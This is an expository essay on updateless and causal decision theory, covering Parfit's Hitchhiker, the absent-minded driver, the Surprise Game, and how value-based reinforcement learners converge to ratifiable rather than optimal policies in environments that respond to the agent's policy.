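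The dependence is one-way because the driver forecasts only whether the hitchhiker will pay. What the hitchhiker does in the desert has no effect in any other branch, so improving it raises V by the improvement multiplied by the probability of being there, which is never negative. The hitchhiker can therefore choose what to do in the desert by considering the desert alone, without updateless reasoning. This would change if the driver also refused to help anyone she expected to survive without her. A hitchhiker who would pay could then lose the ride by being resourceful, and the best choice in the desert could depend on the choice in town.

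An agent following UDT1.0 can solve this problem without choosing a whole policy at once. In the desert it walks, whatever it believes about its behaviour in town. In town it needs a correct belief about what it would do in the desert, and it can work this out because its choice in the desert doesn't depend on its choice in town. Dai's copies couldn't do this because each copy's best choice depended on the other's.

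The order of the choices matters more when the driver is perfect. She never leaves a payer in the desert, so a hitchhiker who takes paying for granted gains nothing by planning to walk. "Pay and wait" and "pay and walk" are both worth 0.4. A hitchhiker who changes one choice at a time, and only for a definite gain, could therefore stay with "pay and wait" forever, even though "refuse and walk" is worth 0.7. To avoid this, the hitchhiker should choose what to do in the desert assuming the driver has already left.

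### The person already in town

A hitchhiker who updates on having reached town ignores D, because refusing is worth 0.5 and paying 0.4 however good or bad the desert would have been. The two standard theories of rational choice both lead to this conclusion. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, an agent who has arrived safely gains nothing more by paying. Evidential decision theory recommends the act one would most want to learn one had performed. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on the website Arbital, an evidential agent who can already see the city reasons that paying would bring no further good news about being there. Followers of either theory who can foresee their own refusal cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave them behind.

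The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, defends this way of reasoning in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his main example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and knows that nothing similar will happen again. Functional decision theory can advise refusing, for the same reason as in the computer virus case. Schwarz considers this insane, since the threat has already arrived: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The same objection applies to the hitchhiker, for whom staying in the desert is no longer a possibility. If paying cannot affect whether the driver stopped, it is hard to see why the hitchhiker should pay.

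Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a decision is also the output of a procedure that other people can predict. The driver can usually predict when a hitchhiker will reason "I am safe now, so I'll keep the money", and brings only one in a hundred such people to town. Nearly everyone stranded in the desert would accept a device that forced them to pay on arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to accept the device, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had it.

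They also point out that paying the driver has the same structure as leaving the $1,000 behind in the problem with two transparent boxes, after seeing that the other box is full. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference may come from the moral overtones of betraying someone who has saved one's life. If so, the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay is weak evidence for updateless choice, because gratitude could produce it too.

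### What a decision theory evaluates

Both sides have the arithmetic right. Among hitchhikers in town, those who refuse have 0.5 and those who pay have 0.4. Among all the hitchhikers the driver meets, if D is 0, those who would pay average 0.396 and those who would refuse average 0.005. Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on the second kind of average, but thinks it is the wrong test. In a comment under the original post, Schwarz proposes comparing how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. On that test, the hitchhiker's arrival in town is part of the problem, so the refuser does better. Schwarz concedes that there is no way to prove this test is better.

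Schwarz holds that a decision theory evaluates an act given the situation in which the agent has to perform it, whereas updateless theorists hold that it evaluates a policy by the prior. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a later critique on LessWrong, puts Schwarz's view more sharply, arguing that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not about which dispositions it would be good to have, which is a separate question. A commenter complained that this wins the argument by definition. Another made a better point in the critique's favour, using the example of an employer who wants to hire someone who won't steal. If an applicant can become trustworthy by deciding to follow functional decision theory, it is unclear why a follower of causal decision theory can't bind themselves in some other way beforehand. A causal agent who sees the problem coming can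 do this, but one who first thinks about it after reaching town has no reason to.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes separating decision theory, which would study which choices are rational, from "commitment theory", which would study what it would have been good to commit oneself to. Once in town, a commitment theorist pays while agreeing that paying is, in itself, irrational. The post names related academic ideas, including Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", which holds that it is rational to carry out a plan even after doing so has become harmful, and Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do.

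The proposal removes much of the dispute over the word "rational", but the right choice in town still depends on what would have happened in the desert. Always paying one's rescuers would be a bad commitment for a hitchhiker who could have reached the camp. To work out which commitment would have been good, the hitchhiker in town still has to determine D, and therefore what they would have done if the driver had left without them.

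The same is true of Schwarz's own alternative. Schwarz asks what an engineer should build to get the most utility over an agent's lifetime, and suggests a causal agent with different preferences, such as one proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in to a blackmailer. A hitchhiker who loses more than 0.1 utility by leaving a debt unpaid would likewise pay in town without updateless reasoning. But they would have this preference whether or not they could have reached the camp alone. If the driver asks for no promise and only predicts whether they will pay, a hitchhiker with this preference who could have reached the camp gets the ride and pays. Their policy is worth 0.403, not counting any utility from the preference itself. An engineer who knew about the camp would have left the preference out and built a hitchhiker whose policy is worth 0.698.

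## The driver who cannot tell two junctions apart

An absent-minded driver may have to choose twice at what is, for him, a single decision point, so he cannot settle his choices in order, as the stranded hitchhiker can by settling the desert first and then the town. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the problem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway takes him home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows that when he reaches a junction he won't be able to tell which one it is, or remember whether he has already passed one.

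### One probability for two junctions

Let p be the probability that he drives on whenever he comes to a junction. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

V = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The derivative of the expected payoff with respect to p is 4 − 6p, so the best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Always driving on gives 1, always leaving gives 0, and tossing a fair coin at each junction gives 1.25.

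A driver who can tell the junctions apart chooses two probabilities, x for driving on at the first and y for driving on at the second. His policy is worth 4x − 3xy. The gain from raising x is 4 − 3y, which is always positive, and the gain from raising y is −3x, which is never positive. He should therefore drive on at the first junction and leave at the second, whatever he would do at the other one, and he gets 4. The cross term −3xy never reverses either decision. If he cannot tell the junctions apart, he must use the same probability p at both, so his policy is worth 4p − 3p², and whether driving on more often increases that value depends on how often he already does.

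The driver has to randomise at the junctions, because if he tosses a coin in the bar to decide between "always drive on" and "always leave", he ends up at the motel or in the disastrous area, and never at home. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that randomising cannot improve on the best deterministic policy unless the agent can meet the same decision point twice on one path, a result they credit to Isbell (1957). Without such repeats, each probability enters V only to the first power, so one of the actions in any mixture does at least as well as the mixture.

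### Deciding on the road

Suppose the driver has planned on p = 2/3 and arrives at a junction. He is certain to reach the first junction and has two chances in three of reaching the second, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 3/5. Now let him reconsider his plan, choosing a new p for this junction and any later one. If α is his probability of being at the first junction, he expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

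which is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α). With α = 3/5 this gives p = 1/3, so he wants to leave twice as often as he planned. Yet his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing, since he always knew that he would reach a junction. The only plan that survives this kind of review is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

If the driver doesn't randomise, his reasoning is circular. Suppose he has planned always to drive on. He then assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each junction, so leaving is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1. But if his plan is to leave, he would have left at the first junction, so he must be there now and should drive on.

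Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but are consistent with each other. On their account, the driver goes wrong when he chooses for both junctions at once. He controls only his action at the junction where he is, and must take his behaviour at the other as given, knowing that he reasons the same way there. A choice that is best under this constraint is "action-optimal", and one that maximises V is "planning-optimal".

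To find the action-optimal choice, the driver weights each junction by the number of visits he expects to make to it on one trip, which is 1 for the first junction and p for the second.

| Junction | Expected visits | Value of driving on | Value of leaving | Gain from driving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 − 3p | 0 | 4 − 3p |
| Second | p | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Weighted total | | 4 − 2p | 4p | 4 − 6p |

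The value of driving on at the first junction depends on p, because p is the probability that he would also drive on at the second. The weighted gain, 4 − 6p, is the same gain he calculated in the bar, and it is zero at p = 2/3. He then has a 3/5 probability of being at the first junction and a 2/5 probability of being at the second. Both actions are worth 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

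Wei Dai compared this account with UDT in a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. If the driver can randomise, a planning-optimal choice is always action-optimal. If he can't, always driving on is still the best plan, but no choice is action-optimal, because a driver who always drives on would rather leave and one who always leaves would rather drive on. Dai wondered why Aumann and colleagues did not simply have the driver recalculate the best plan at each junction and follow it, which is in effect what UDT recommends. Dai also found UDT unsatisfying here because it gives the right answer without using the probability of being at the first junction, and so doesn't explain what that probability is for.

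Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They call Aumann and colleagues' assumptions about how the driver must reason plausible but not compelling, and ask why he should think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

They also discuss a model by Gilboa, in which two separate agents of the driver are equally likely to face the first junction. If the agents drive on with probabilities x and y, V is 2x + 2y − 3xy. The negative cross term now entangles the two choices, since the gain from raising x is 2 − 3y. In one equilibrium, both agents drive on with probability 2/3, and V is again 4/3. In another, one agent always leaves and the other always drives on, and V is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver in the original problem cannot achieve this second equilibrium. He would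 need something to distinguish his two selves, like the numbers that distinguish Dai's copies.

### Matching the weights to the theory

Weighting places by expected visits is called "thirding", after the answer it gives in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice without remembering any earlier waking. The rival method, "halving", divides the probability of each whole journey equally among the places on it that look alike. Under halving, the driver's probability of being at the first junction is 1 − p/2 instead of 1/(1 + p).

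Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet on which halving can lose money. A fair coin sends a traveller down a road with one stop or a road with two, and all the stops look alike. At every stop, someone offers him a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-stop road and loses $1 on the two-stop road. If he uses halving, he gives each road a probability of 1/2 and accepts. But he accepts twice on the two-stop road and loses $2, so he loses 45 cents on average. If he uses thirding, he gives the one-stop road a probability of 1/3 and declines.

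A traveller who uses halving can also avoid the loss by reasoning as an evidential decision theorist. He assumes that if he accepts now, he accepts at every stop, so he compares an even chance of winning $1.10 with an even chance of losing $2, and declines. Halving suits an evidential reasoner, who already counts every repetition of the choice, while thirding suits a causal reasoner, who counts the effects of one choice at a time.

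For the absent-minded driver, the four combinations come out as follows.

| Weights | What the driver takes himself to be choosing | p | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| thirding | his action at this junction | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| halving | his action at this junction | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| thirding | his probability at both junctions | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| halving | his probability at both junctions | 2/3 | 1.33 |

The 0.53 comes from a comment under Dai's post, which also explains the mistake. A trip past both junctions involves two decisions but has only one payoff, which this calculation counts twice. Halving gives each junction half the weight of such a trip, so the payoff is counted once in total.

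Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Lost memories and useless coins* that all four combinations have different solutions. Two of them appear as 2/3 in the table, but at that probability the causal driver is indifferent between his actions, whereas the evidential driver prefers 2/3 to every other probability.

### Every best policy is locally stable

Jessica Taylor showed that the match between the driver's two calculations follows from a general result. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* considers an agent that moves through a series of states and sees an observation in each. Several states may look the same, and the agent acts only on what it sees now. CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA, the self-indication assumption, weights each state by how often the agent expects to visit it. Taylor proved that if a policy has the highest V, a causal reasoner with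 these weights never wants to deviate from it. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved much the same result for decision trees.

The proof starts by making the agent take action a slightly more often, and action b slightly less often, on one observation. The rate at which V changes is a sum over the states with that observation. Each term is the expected number of visits to the state times the difference in value between taking a once there and taking b once, with the rest of the policy unchanged. If a causal reasoner prefers a, the sum is positive, so a small enough shift towards a raises V and the original policy was not the best.

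The driver's case shows why it does no harm to imagine deviating only once. If he raises p by a small amount e, V changes by

(4 − 6p)e − 3e².

The first term is the causal reasoner's gain. The second arises because the driver would change his behaviour at both junctions, and it becomes negligible as e shrinks.

Taylor's framework also covers counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent. A causal reasoner who sees tails gives weight 1/2 to being the real agent and 1/2 to being the copy. With the $10 payment and the $100 prize, the weighted gain from paying is $45, so the causal reasoner pays. The updateless calculation gives the same gain.

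Many predictors don't run copies of the agent. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask when an imaginary set of copies can stand in for such a predictor. For example, if a predictor is right 75 per cent of the time, the agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, guesses at random on heads and simulates the agent on tails. They prove that an exact substitute exists only if the predictor's response to the agent's probabilities is a certain kind of polynomial, and that approximate substitutes exist whenever the response is continuous.

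The method can fail when the response jumps. Suppose Omega hands over the $100 only if the agent's probability of paying is at least 1/2. No finite number of copies could produce this jump. The best policy is to pay with probability exactly 1/2, for a value of 47.5. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with jumps, a causal reasoner won't reach the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about where it is.

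Taylor's theorem also assumes that if an agent in one state cannot rule out being in another, the reverse is also true. This assumption would fail, for example, if the driver recognised the first junction on reaching it but, at the second, could not rule out being at the first. Board drops the assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, constructs a case where it fails and a planning-optimal policy is not action-optimal, and shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

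### Stable policies that are not best

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. In the absent-minded driver's problem only p = 2/3 is stable, but the game from Tewolde and colleagues with the value

V = 5lrq + r(1 − q)

has several stable policies. Here l and r are again the probabilities of left and right at the decision point that can come up twice, where the player may also choose centre, and q is the probability of choosing X over Y at the other.

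| First decision point | Second | V | Stable for a causal reasoner? | Stable for an evidential reasoner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always centre | X | 0 | yes | no |
| always right | Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| left or right, 1/2 each | X | 5/4 | yes | yes |

A player who always chooses centre gets nothing. The payoff of 5 requires one left and one right, so deviating from centre once does not help, and the causal reasoner keeps choosing centre. An evidential reasoner assumes that any new probabilities would apply on both visits, so it switches to an even mixture of left and right, which raises V to 5/4.

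Both reasoners get stuck at the policy "right, then Y". V falls from 1 to 0 if the player switches to X but still chooses right, and to 1/2 if the player mixes left and right equally but still chooses Y. Reaching 5/4 requires making both changes together, just as leaving "always $10" required a joint change in the coin game.

Caspar Oesterheld described the evidential result in a comment under Taylor's post. An evidential reasoner with halving weights asks what would happen if it chose differently every time it made the present observation, with the rest of its policy held fixed. Halving divides each history's probability by the number of times the observation occurs in it, and summing over those occurrences cancels the division. Histories without the observation don't affect the comparison, because the agent's response to an observation cannot change the chance of ever making it. So the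 agent maximises V over its behaviour at one decision point. Every best policy passes this test, and only the best policies pass it when there is just one decision point.

When there are several decision points, other policies can pass too. Dai objected that excluding histories that lack the present observation is useless at best, and that holding the rest of the policy fixed prevents coordination between agents who see different things. Oesterheld agreed that such coordination suffers but saw no evidential way to fix it, since an agent may favour one policy after one observation and a different policy after another. Oesterheld thought that an agent can have consistent preferences over whole policies only if it evaluates them from a standpoint before any observation.

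The result also depends on treating a choice as evidence only about occasions with exactly the same observation. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) considers an agent whose choice is also evidence about what it does after different but symmetric observations. Conitzer constructs a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss, and argues that it works against evidential reasoners whether they use halving or thirding.

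Causal reasoners who use thirding also face a Dutch book, which Korzukhin presents in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020). A commenter on Taylor's post cites that paper for further examples of inferior policies that satisfy Taylor's condition. An agent that chooses the whole policy by V avoids such Dutch books if it can refuse every bet, because refusing is worth more than a certain loss.

### Finding a stable policy and finding the best one

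Tewolde and colleagues prove in a 2023 paper that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with a single decision point in a tree three moves deep. They also show that no approximation scheme stays efficient as the permitted error shrinks, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal. Allowing a fixed margin of error doesn't make the problem easy either. Tewolde and colleagues state in a 2026 paper that it is NP-complete to tell whether some policy reaches a given value or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin.

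Stable policies are easier to find, at least for a causal reasoner. The 2023 paper proves that they are exactly the points that satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a maximum of V. If one can easily calculate a lower limit on how often the agent visits any decision point it reaches at all, as in the absent-minded driver's problem, then finding a stable policy to high precision belongs to a complexity class called CLS. This class covers searches for a point where small continuous changes bring no further improvement. Problems in CLS can still be difficult, and finding a stable policy is among the hardest of them, but it cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

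The advantage disappears if the agent wants a good stable policy. The best policy is itself stable, so some stable policy reaches a given value exactly when the best policy does, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard.

Less is known about evidential reasoners. If no decision point can come up twice on one path, the two kinds of stability coincide, so they are equally hard to find. If decision points can repeat, the evidential reasoner has to find the best mixture at each one, which can itself be hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the comparison to several players and finds that causal equilibria are in general strictly easier to find than evidential or Nash equilibria, under standard complexity assumptions. With several forgetful players, a Nash equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is very hard.

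An agent could safely stop at the first stable policy it found if it knew that V was concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. The driver's V is concave, so his only stable policy is also the best. But *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025), which uses the driver as its example of imperfect recall, shows that checking for concavity is hard in general.

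The method an agent uses to look for a stable policy matters a good deal in practice. In a 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems, including some about testing AI agents in simulations and some about AI systems that must forget private data. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, finished only on tiny problems. Projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the policy a short way in the direction that raises V fastest, could handle much larger ones. Regret matching was faster still, often by several orders of magnitude.

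Regret matching keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the agent's current mixture. The agent plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If the driver starts at p = 1/2, the weighted values of driving on and leaving are 3 and 2, and the mixture is worth 2.5. The totals become 0.5 and −0.5, so he next tries p = 1. There, the values are 2 and 4 and the mixture is worth 2, so the totals become 0.5 and 1.5, and p drops to 1/4. The next two values of p are about 0.73 and 0.66, close to 2/3. On the test problems, regret matching consistently found policies at least as good as gradient descent did, and often better, but neither method is guaranteed to find the best policy.

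## The surprise game: when your own habits prepare the opponent

The absent-minded driver's probability of driving on enters V twice because he may have to act twice. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, the agent acts only once, but an opponent responds to how likely the agent was to act that way. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster for resources. It wins the fight and gets 1 if the monster is unprepared, but loses and gets 0 if the monster is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability that the agent fights.

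Let p be the probability of fighting. The agent takes the safe reward with probability 1 − p and beats an unprepared monster with probability p(1 − p), so

V = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

V is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16, or 0.5625. An agent that never fights gets 0.5, and one that always fights gets 0 because the monster is always ready for it.

### Affine probabilities without affine utility

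Diffractor describes a decision problem by a rule that takes the agent's observations so far and its whole policy, and gives the probability of each possible next observation. If these probabilities are affine in the policy, changing the agent's behaviour at one decision point has the same effect on them whatever the agent does elsewhere. Affine problems also take far fewer numbers to specify. For an agent with two actions and two possible observations over five steps, Diffractor's rough formulas give about 4,000 numbers for an affine problem, compared with about 275 billion for an unrestricted one.

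The Surprise Game passes this test. The agent fights with probability p, and an agent that fights wins with probability 1 − p. Both probabilities are affine in p. But to win, the agent has to fight and find the monster unprepared, so V contains the product p(1 − p), which has a p² term.

UDT1.0 evaluates one action at a time, so it needs V itself to be affine. In the Surprise Game, the gain from raising p is 0.5 − 2p, which is positive below p = 1/4 and negative above it. If an agent following UDT1.0 treats its options as "I fight" and "I take the safe reward", it compares only p = 1 with p = 0. It finds that fighting is worth nothing, so it plays safe and gets 1/16 less than it would at p = 1/4.

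With only one decision point, the agent can easily fix the problem by counting "fight with probability 1/4" as one of its available actions and comparing all such mixtures. UDT1.0 then gives the same answer as UDT1.1, because a mixture at the only decision point is a whole policy.

### Day and night

The remedy no longer works when there are two decision points. The following version is an added illustration, not one of Diffractor's examples. The agent is equally likely to meet the monster by day or by night, and it can see which it is. It fights with probability p by day and q by night. The monster responds only to the average, so it is ready with probability (p + q)/2 at any hour. Then

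V = 0.5 + (p + q)/4 − (p + q)²/4.

The gain from raising p is 1/4 − (p + q)/2, so the best daytime rate is 1/2 − q, or zero if q is more than 1/2. The same holds for q, with p and q swapped. The two rates are mutually dependent, and their cross term, −pq/2, is negative because fighting at night makes the monster readier by day.

Every policy with p + q = 1/2 is worth 9/16, so the agent has many best policies. If the daytime self assumes that the agent never fights at night, and the night-time self assumes that it never fights by day, each fights half the time and V falls to 0.5. Dai's numbered copies have the same difficulty. But the day-and-night game has no trap like "always $10" in the coin game, because V is concave. If the daytime self knows the true night-time rate, and that rate is at most 1/2, it can reach 9/16 by changing only its own rate.

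An agent that cannot randomise can also use observations in place of a coin. If it can distinguish only day from night, fighting only by day is worth 0.5, no better than never fighting. If it can distinguish four equal watches of the 24 hours, it can fight in one and play safe in the other three. The monster is then ready a quarter of the time, so the policy is worth 9/16. The watches do not affect the payoffs. They help in the same way as the copies' numbers, and only if the agent's selves agree on which watch to fight in.

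### Taking the monster as it is

Suppose instead that the agent treats the monster's readiness as a fixed fact. If the monster is ready with probability r, fighting is worth 1 − r, so the agent fights when r is below 1/2 and plays safe when r is above 1/2. But in the original game r always equals p, so an agent that always plays safe finds the monster unprepared and wants to fight, while one that always fights finds it ready and wants to stop. The only rate at which the agent has no reason to change is p = 1/2.

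| p | Value of fighting | Value of playing safe | V | Gain from fighting more, readiness fixed | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

At p = 1/2 the policy is worth 0.5, the same as never fighting. In the day-and-night version, the same reasoning leads to p + q = 1, which is also worth 0.5. The agent loses the whole benefit of being able to fight, whatever the size of the safe reward. If the safe reward is s, the agent settles at p = 1 − s and gets s. The best policy is to fight half as often, which is worth s + (1 − s)²/4. With a safe reward of 0.1, that is about 0.30 instead of 0.1.

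The true gain from raising p is (0.5 − p) − p. The term in brackets is the advantage of fighting over playing safe at the monster's current readiness. The final −p is the loss from making the monster readier for all the agent's fights, which an agent that treats readiness as fixed leaves out. Work by Cooper and colleagues on predictors that simulate the agent implies that a causal reasoner who allows for being the simulation also counts this loss, and so has no reason to move from p = 1/4.

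### Learning from an environment that responds

An agent can make the same mistake without a theory of the monster, by trying both actions and recording what each one earns. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens to agents that learn this way when the environment responds to their policy.

Bell and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The car has fewer accidents on careful days, which probably outweighs the longer journeys. But if a manufacturer then releases many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut in front of them. Journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested,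 and some of the safety benefit disappears. The paper cites reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars in this way.

A Newcomblike decision process models such cases. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state and its reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities also depend directly on the agent's policy, including the probabilities of actions it doesn't take on this occasion. Whoever responds to the policy need not respond rationally, unlike a second player in a game who sees the agent's strategy and makes the best reply. The Surprise Game is a Newcomblike decision process with a single state. Playing safe earns 0.5, and fighting earns 1 with probability 1 − p.

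Bell and colleagues study value-based agents. These agents keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward each action leads to in each state. They update the estimates from experience and favour actions with high ones. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it experiments. A softmax agent chooses every action with some probability, giving more to those with higher estimates, and a "temperature" controls how strongly it favours them. Both kinds of agent usually experiment less over time.

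### Ratifiable policies

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected value, given that the agent is following that policy. It is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes are equally good, even if some action it never takes would be better. The idea comes from ratificationism, the philosophical doctrine that, very roughly, a decision is rational only if the act it selects has the highest expected utility given that decision.

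In the Surprise Game, only p = 1/2 is strongly ratifiable. "Never fight" is weakly ratifiable because it uses only one action, but it isn't strongly ratifiable, since the monster is then unprepared and a fight would succeed. The best policy, p = 1/4, is not even weakly ratifiable, because fighting is then worth 0.75 and playing safe 0.5, yet the agent should still play safe three times out of four.

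Bell and colleagues' central theorem concerns agents that, in the limit, take only the actions with the highest Q-values. If such an agent's policy converges, and its Q-values become accurate when it does, then the final policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often. This is because, if the final policy included an action that was worse than another by some margin, the Q-values would eventually reflect the difference and the agent would stop taking the worse action. Standard ways of updating Q-values meet the accuracy condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the agent keeps trying every action, and the learning rates are suitable. If the agent gives up trying some actions, its estimates for them may be wrong, and the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability.

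The theorem implies that these agents cannot settle on 1/4 in the Surprise Game. In other problems they can fall much further short of the best policy. Bell and colleagues give an example in which the agent takes the first of two actions with probability x. It loses 100(x − 1/2)² whichever action it takes, and gains 1 if it takes the first. The best policy is x = 101/200, worth about 0.5. But for any fixed policy the first action is better by 1, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take it, which is worth −24.

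Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists when the environment responds continuously to the agent's policy. They consider continuity realistic because even someone with the agent's source code may find it easier to estimate its action probabilities by sampling than to calculate them exactly. How well a ratifiable policy performs depends on the problem.

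| Problem | V | Best policy | Strongly ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise Game, fighting with probability x | 0.5 + 0.5x − x² | x = 1/4, worth 0.5625 | x = 1/2, worth 0.5 |
| Newcomb's problem, taking one box with probability x | 5 + 5x | x = 1, worth 10 | x = 0, worth 5 |
| Death in Damascus, staying with probability x | 20x(1 − x) | x = 1/2, worth 5 | x = 1/2, worth 5 |
| Coordination game, choosing a with probability x | 2x² + (1 − x)² | x = 1, worth 2 | x = 1, 0 or 1/3, worth 2, 1 and 2/3 |

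In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts 10 in the closed box with probability x, and the other box holds 5. In Death in Damascus, the agent either stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, and avoiding Death is worth 10. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. In the coordination game, the agent plays with somebody who uses the same policy. They get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing otherwise.

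Newcomb's problem shows that these learners fail for a different reason from UDT1.0. V is affine in this problem, so an agent following UDT1.0 only has to compare 10 with 5, and it takes one box. But for any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A value-based agent that keeps trying both actions records this difference accurately, and if its policy converges, it converges to taking both boxes. The agent can't tell from its records that the closed box would have been full more often if the agent had been less inclined to take both.

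### When the learner never settles

An ε-greedy agent always favours one action, so it cannot hold its probability of fighting at 1/2 as ε shrinks. Since no other policy is strongly ratifiable, the agent cannot converge in the Surprise Game if it keeps experimenting forever. While it plays safe, its occasional experimental fights catch the monster unprepared, and the Q-value of fighting rises above 0.5. The agent then switches to fighting, finds the monster ready, and loses until the estimate falls again.

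Bell and colleagues also ask how often such an agent takes each action in the long run. They prove that, in a problem with one state, if the frequencies converge, every action with a positive long-run frequency must be equally good when the agent always takes it. In the Surprise Game, always playing safe is worth 0.5 and always fighting is worth 0, so only one of them can have a positive long-run frequency. That action must be playing safe, because an agent that nearly always fought would find that playing safe earned more. As the ε-greedy agent experiments less, it fights less often, and its average reward approaches 0.5, the same as for an agent that converges to p = 1/2.

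Softmax agents can mix evenly, but they don't always converge either. Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three actions, in which mixing evenly is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Near that mixture, taking one action slightly more often than the others raises that action's reward, so the agent's updates push it away from the mixture. They prove that, under mild conditions on how it learns, a softmax agent almost surely never converges to the even mixture.

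Their experiments test less contrived problems. In one, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so the best policy, which is also the only strongly ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Going to Aleppo is worth about 6.7 under that policy, but 5 to an agent that always goes there. They lowered the softmax agent's temperature as n^(−α), where n is the number of rounds, and counted a run as successful if the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. They ran the agent 20,000 times for each value of α, and 510,000 times for each value in a finer grid between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success rate showed a kink. The agent converged reliably as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

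In the other game, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probability as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Bell and colleagues plotted five runs of a softmax agent and five of an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01. None of the runs converged, and the ε-greedy agents switched between moves in cycles that grew steadily longer. They conjecture that neither kind of agent can converge in this game.

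Failing to converge helps the agent here. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, which is worth −3 and is the worst possible policy, since the agent then loses as often as possible. An agent that always plays rock draws every round. An ε-greedy agent that sticks to one move for long stretches also mostly draws, and loses only about 0.09 per round.

All these problems have a single state, and Bell and colleagues chose them to make the environment respond as strongly as possible to the agent's policy. They expect most real environments to respond to the policy only partly. A self-driving car's surroundings, for example, react mostly to what the car does rather than to what it was likely to do, so a value-based agent might drive reasonably well.

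### From stable policies to best ones

Later work mostly calls environments that respond to the policy "performative". Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a performatively optimal policy, which has the highest V, from a performatively stable one, which is optimal in the environment it produces. Performative stability is close to strong ratifiability, but it considers changes to the whole policy.

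They illustrate the difference with a problem in which V is 1/2 + kx(1 − 2x), where k is a small positive constant and x is the probability of taking the first of two actions. The best policy is x = 1/4. With k = 1/2, which is larger than they allow, this is the same curve as in the Surprise Game. But the stable policy is x = 0 here and x = 1/2 in the Surprise Game, because the rewards of the separate actions differ. Two problems can therefore have the same value curve and still lead learners to different policies, although here both stable policies are worth 0.5.

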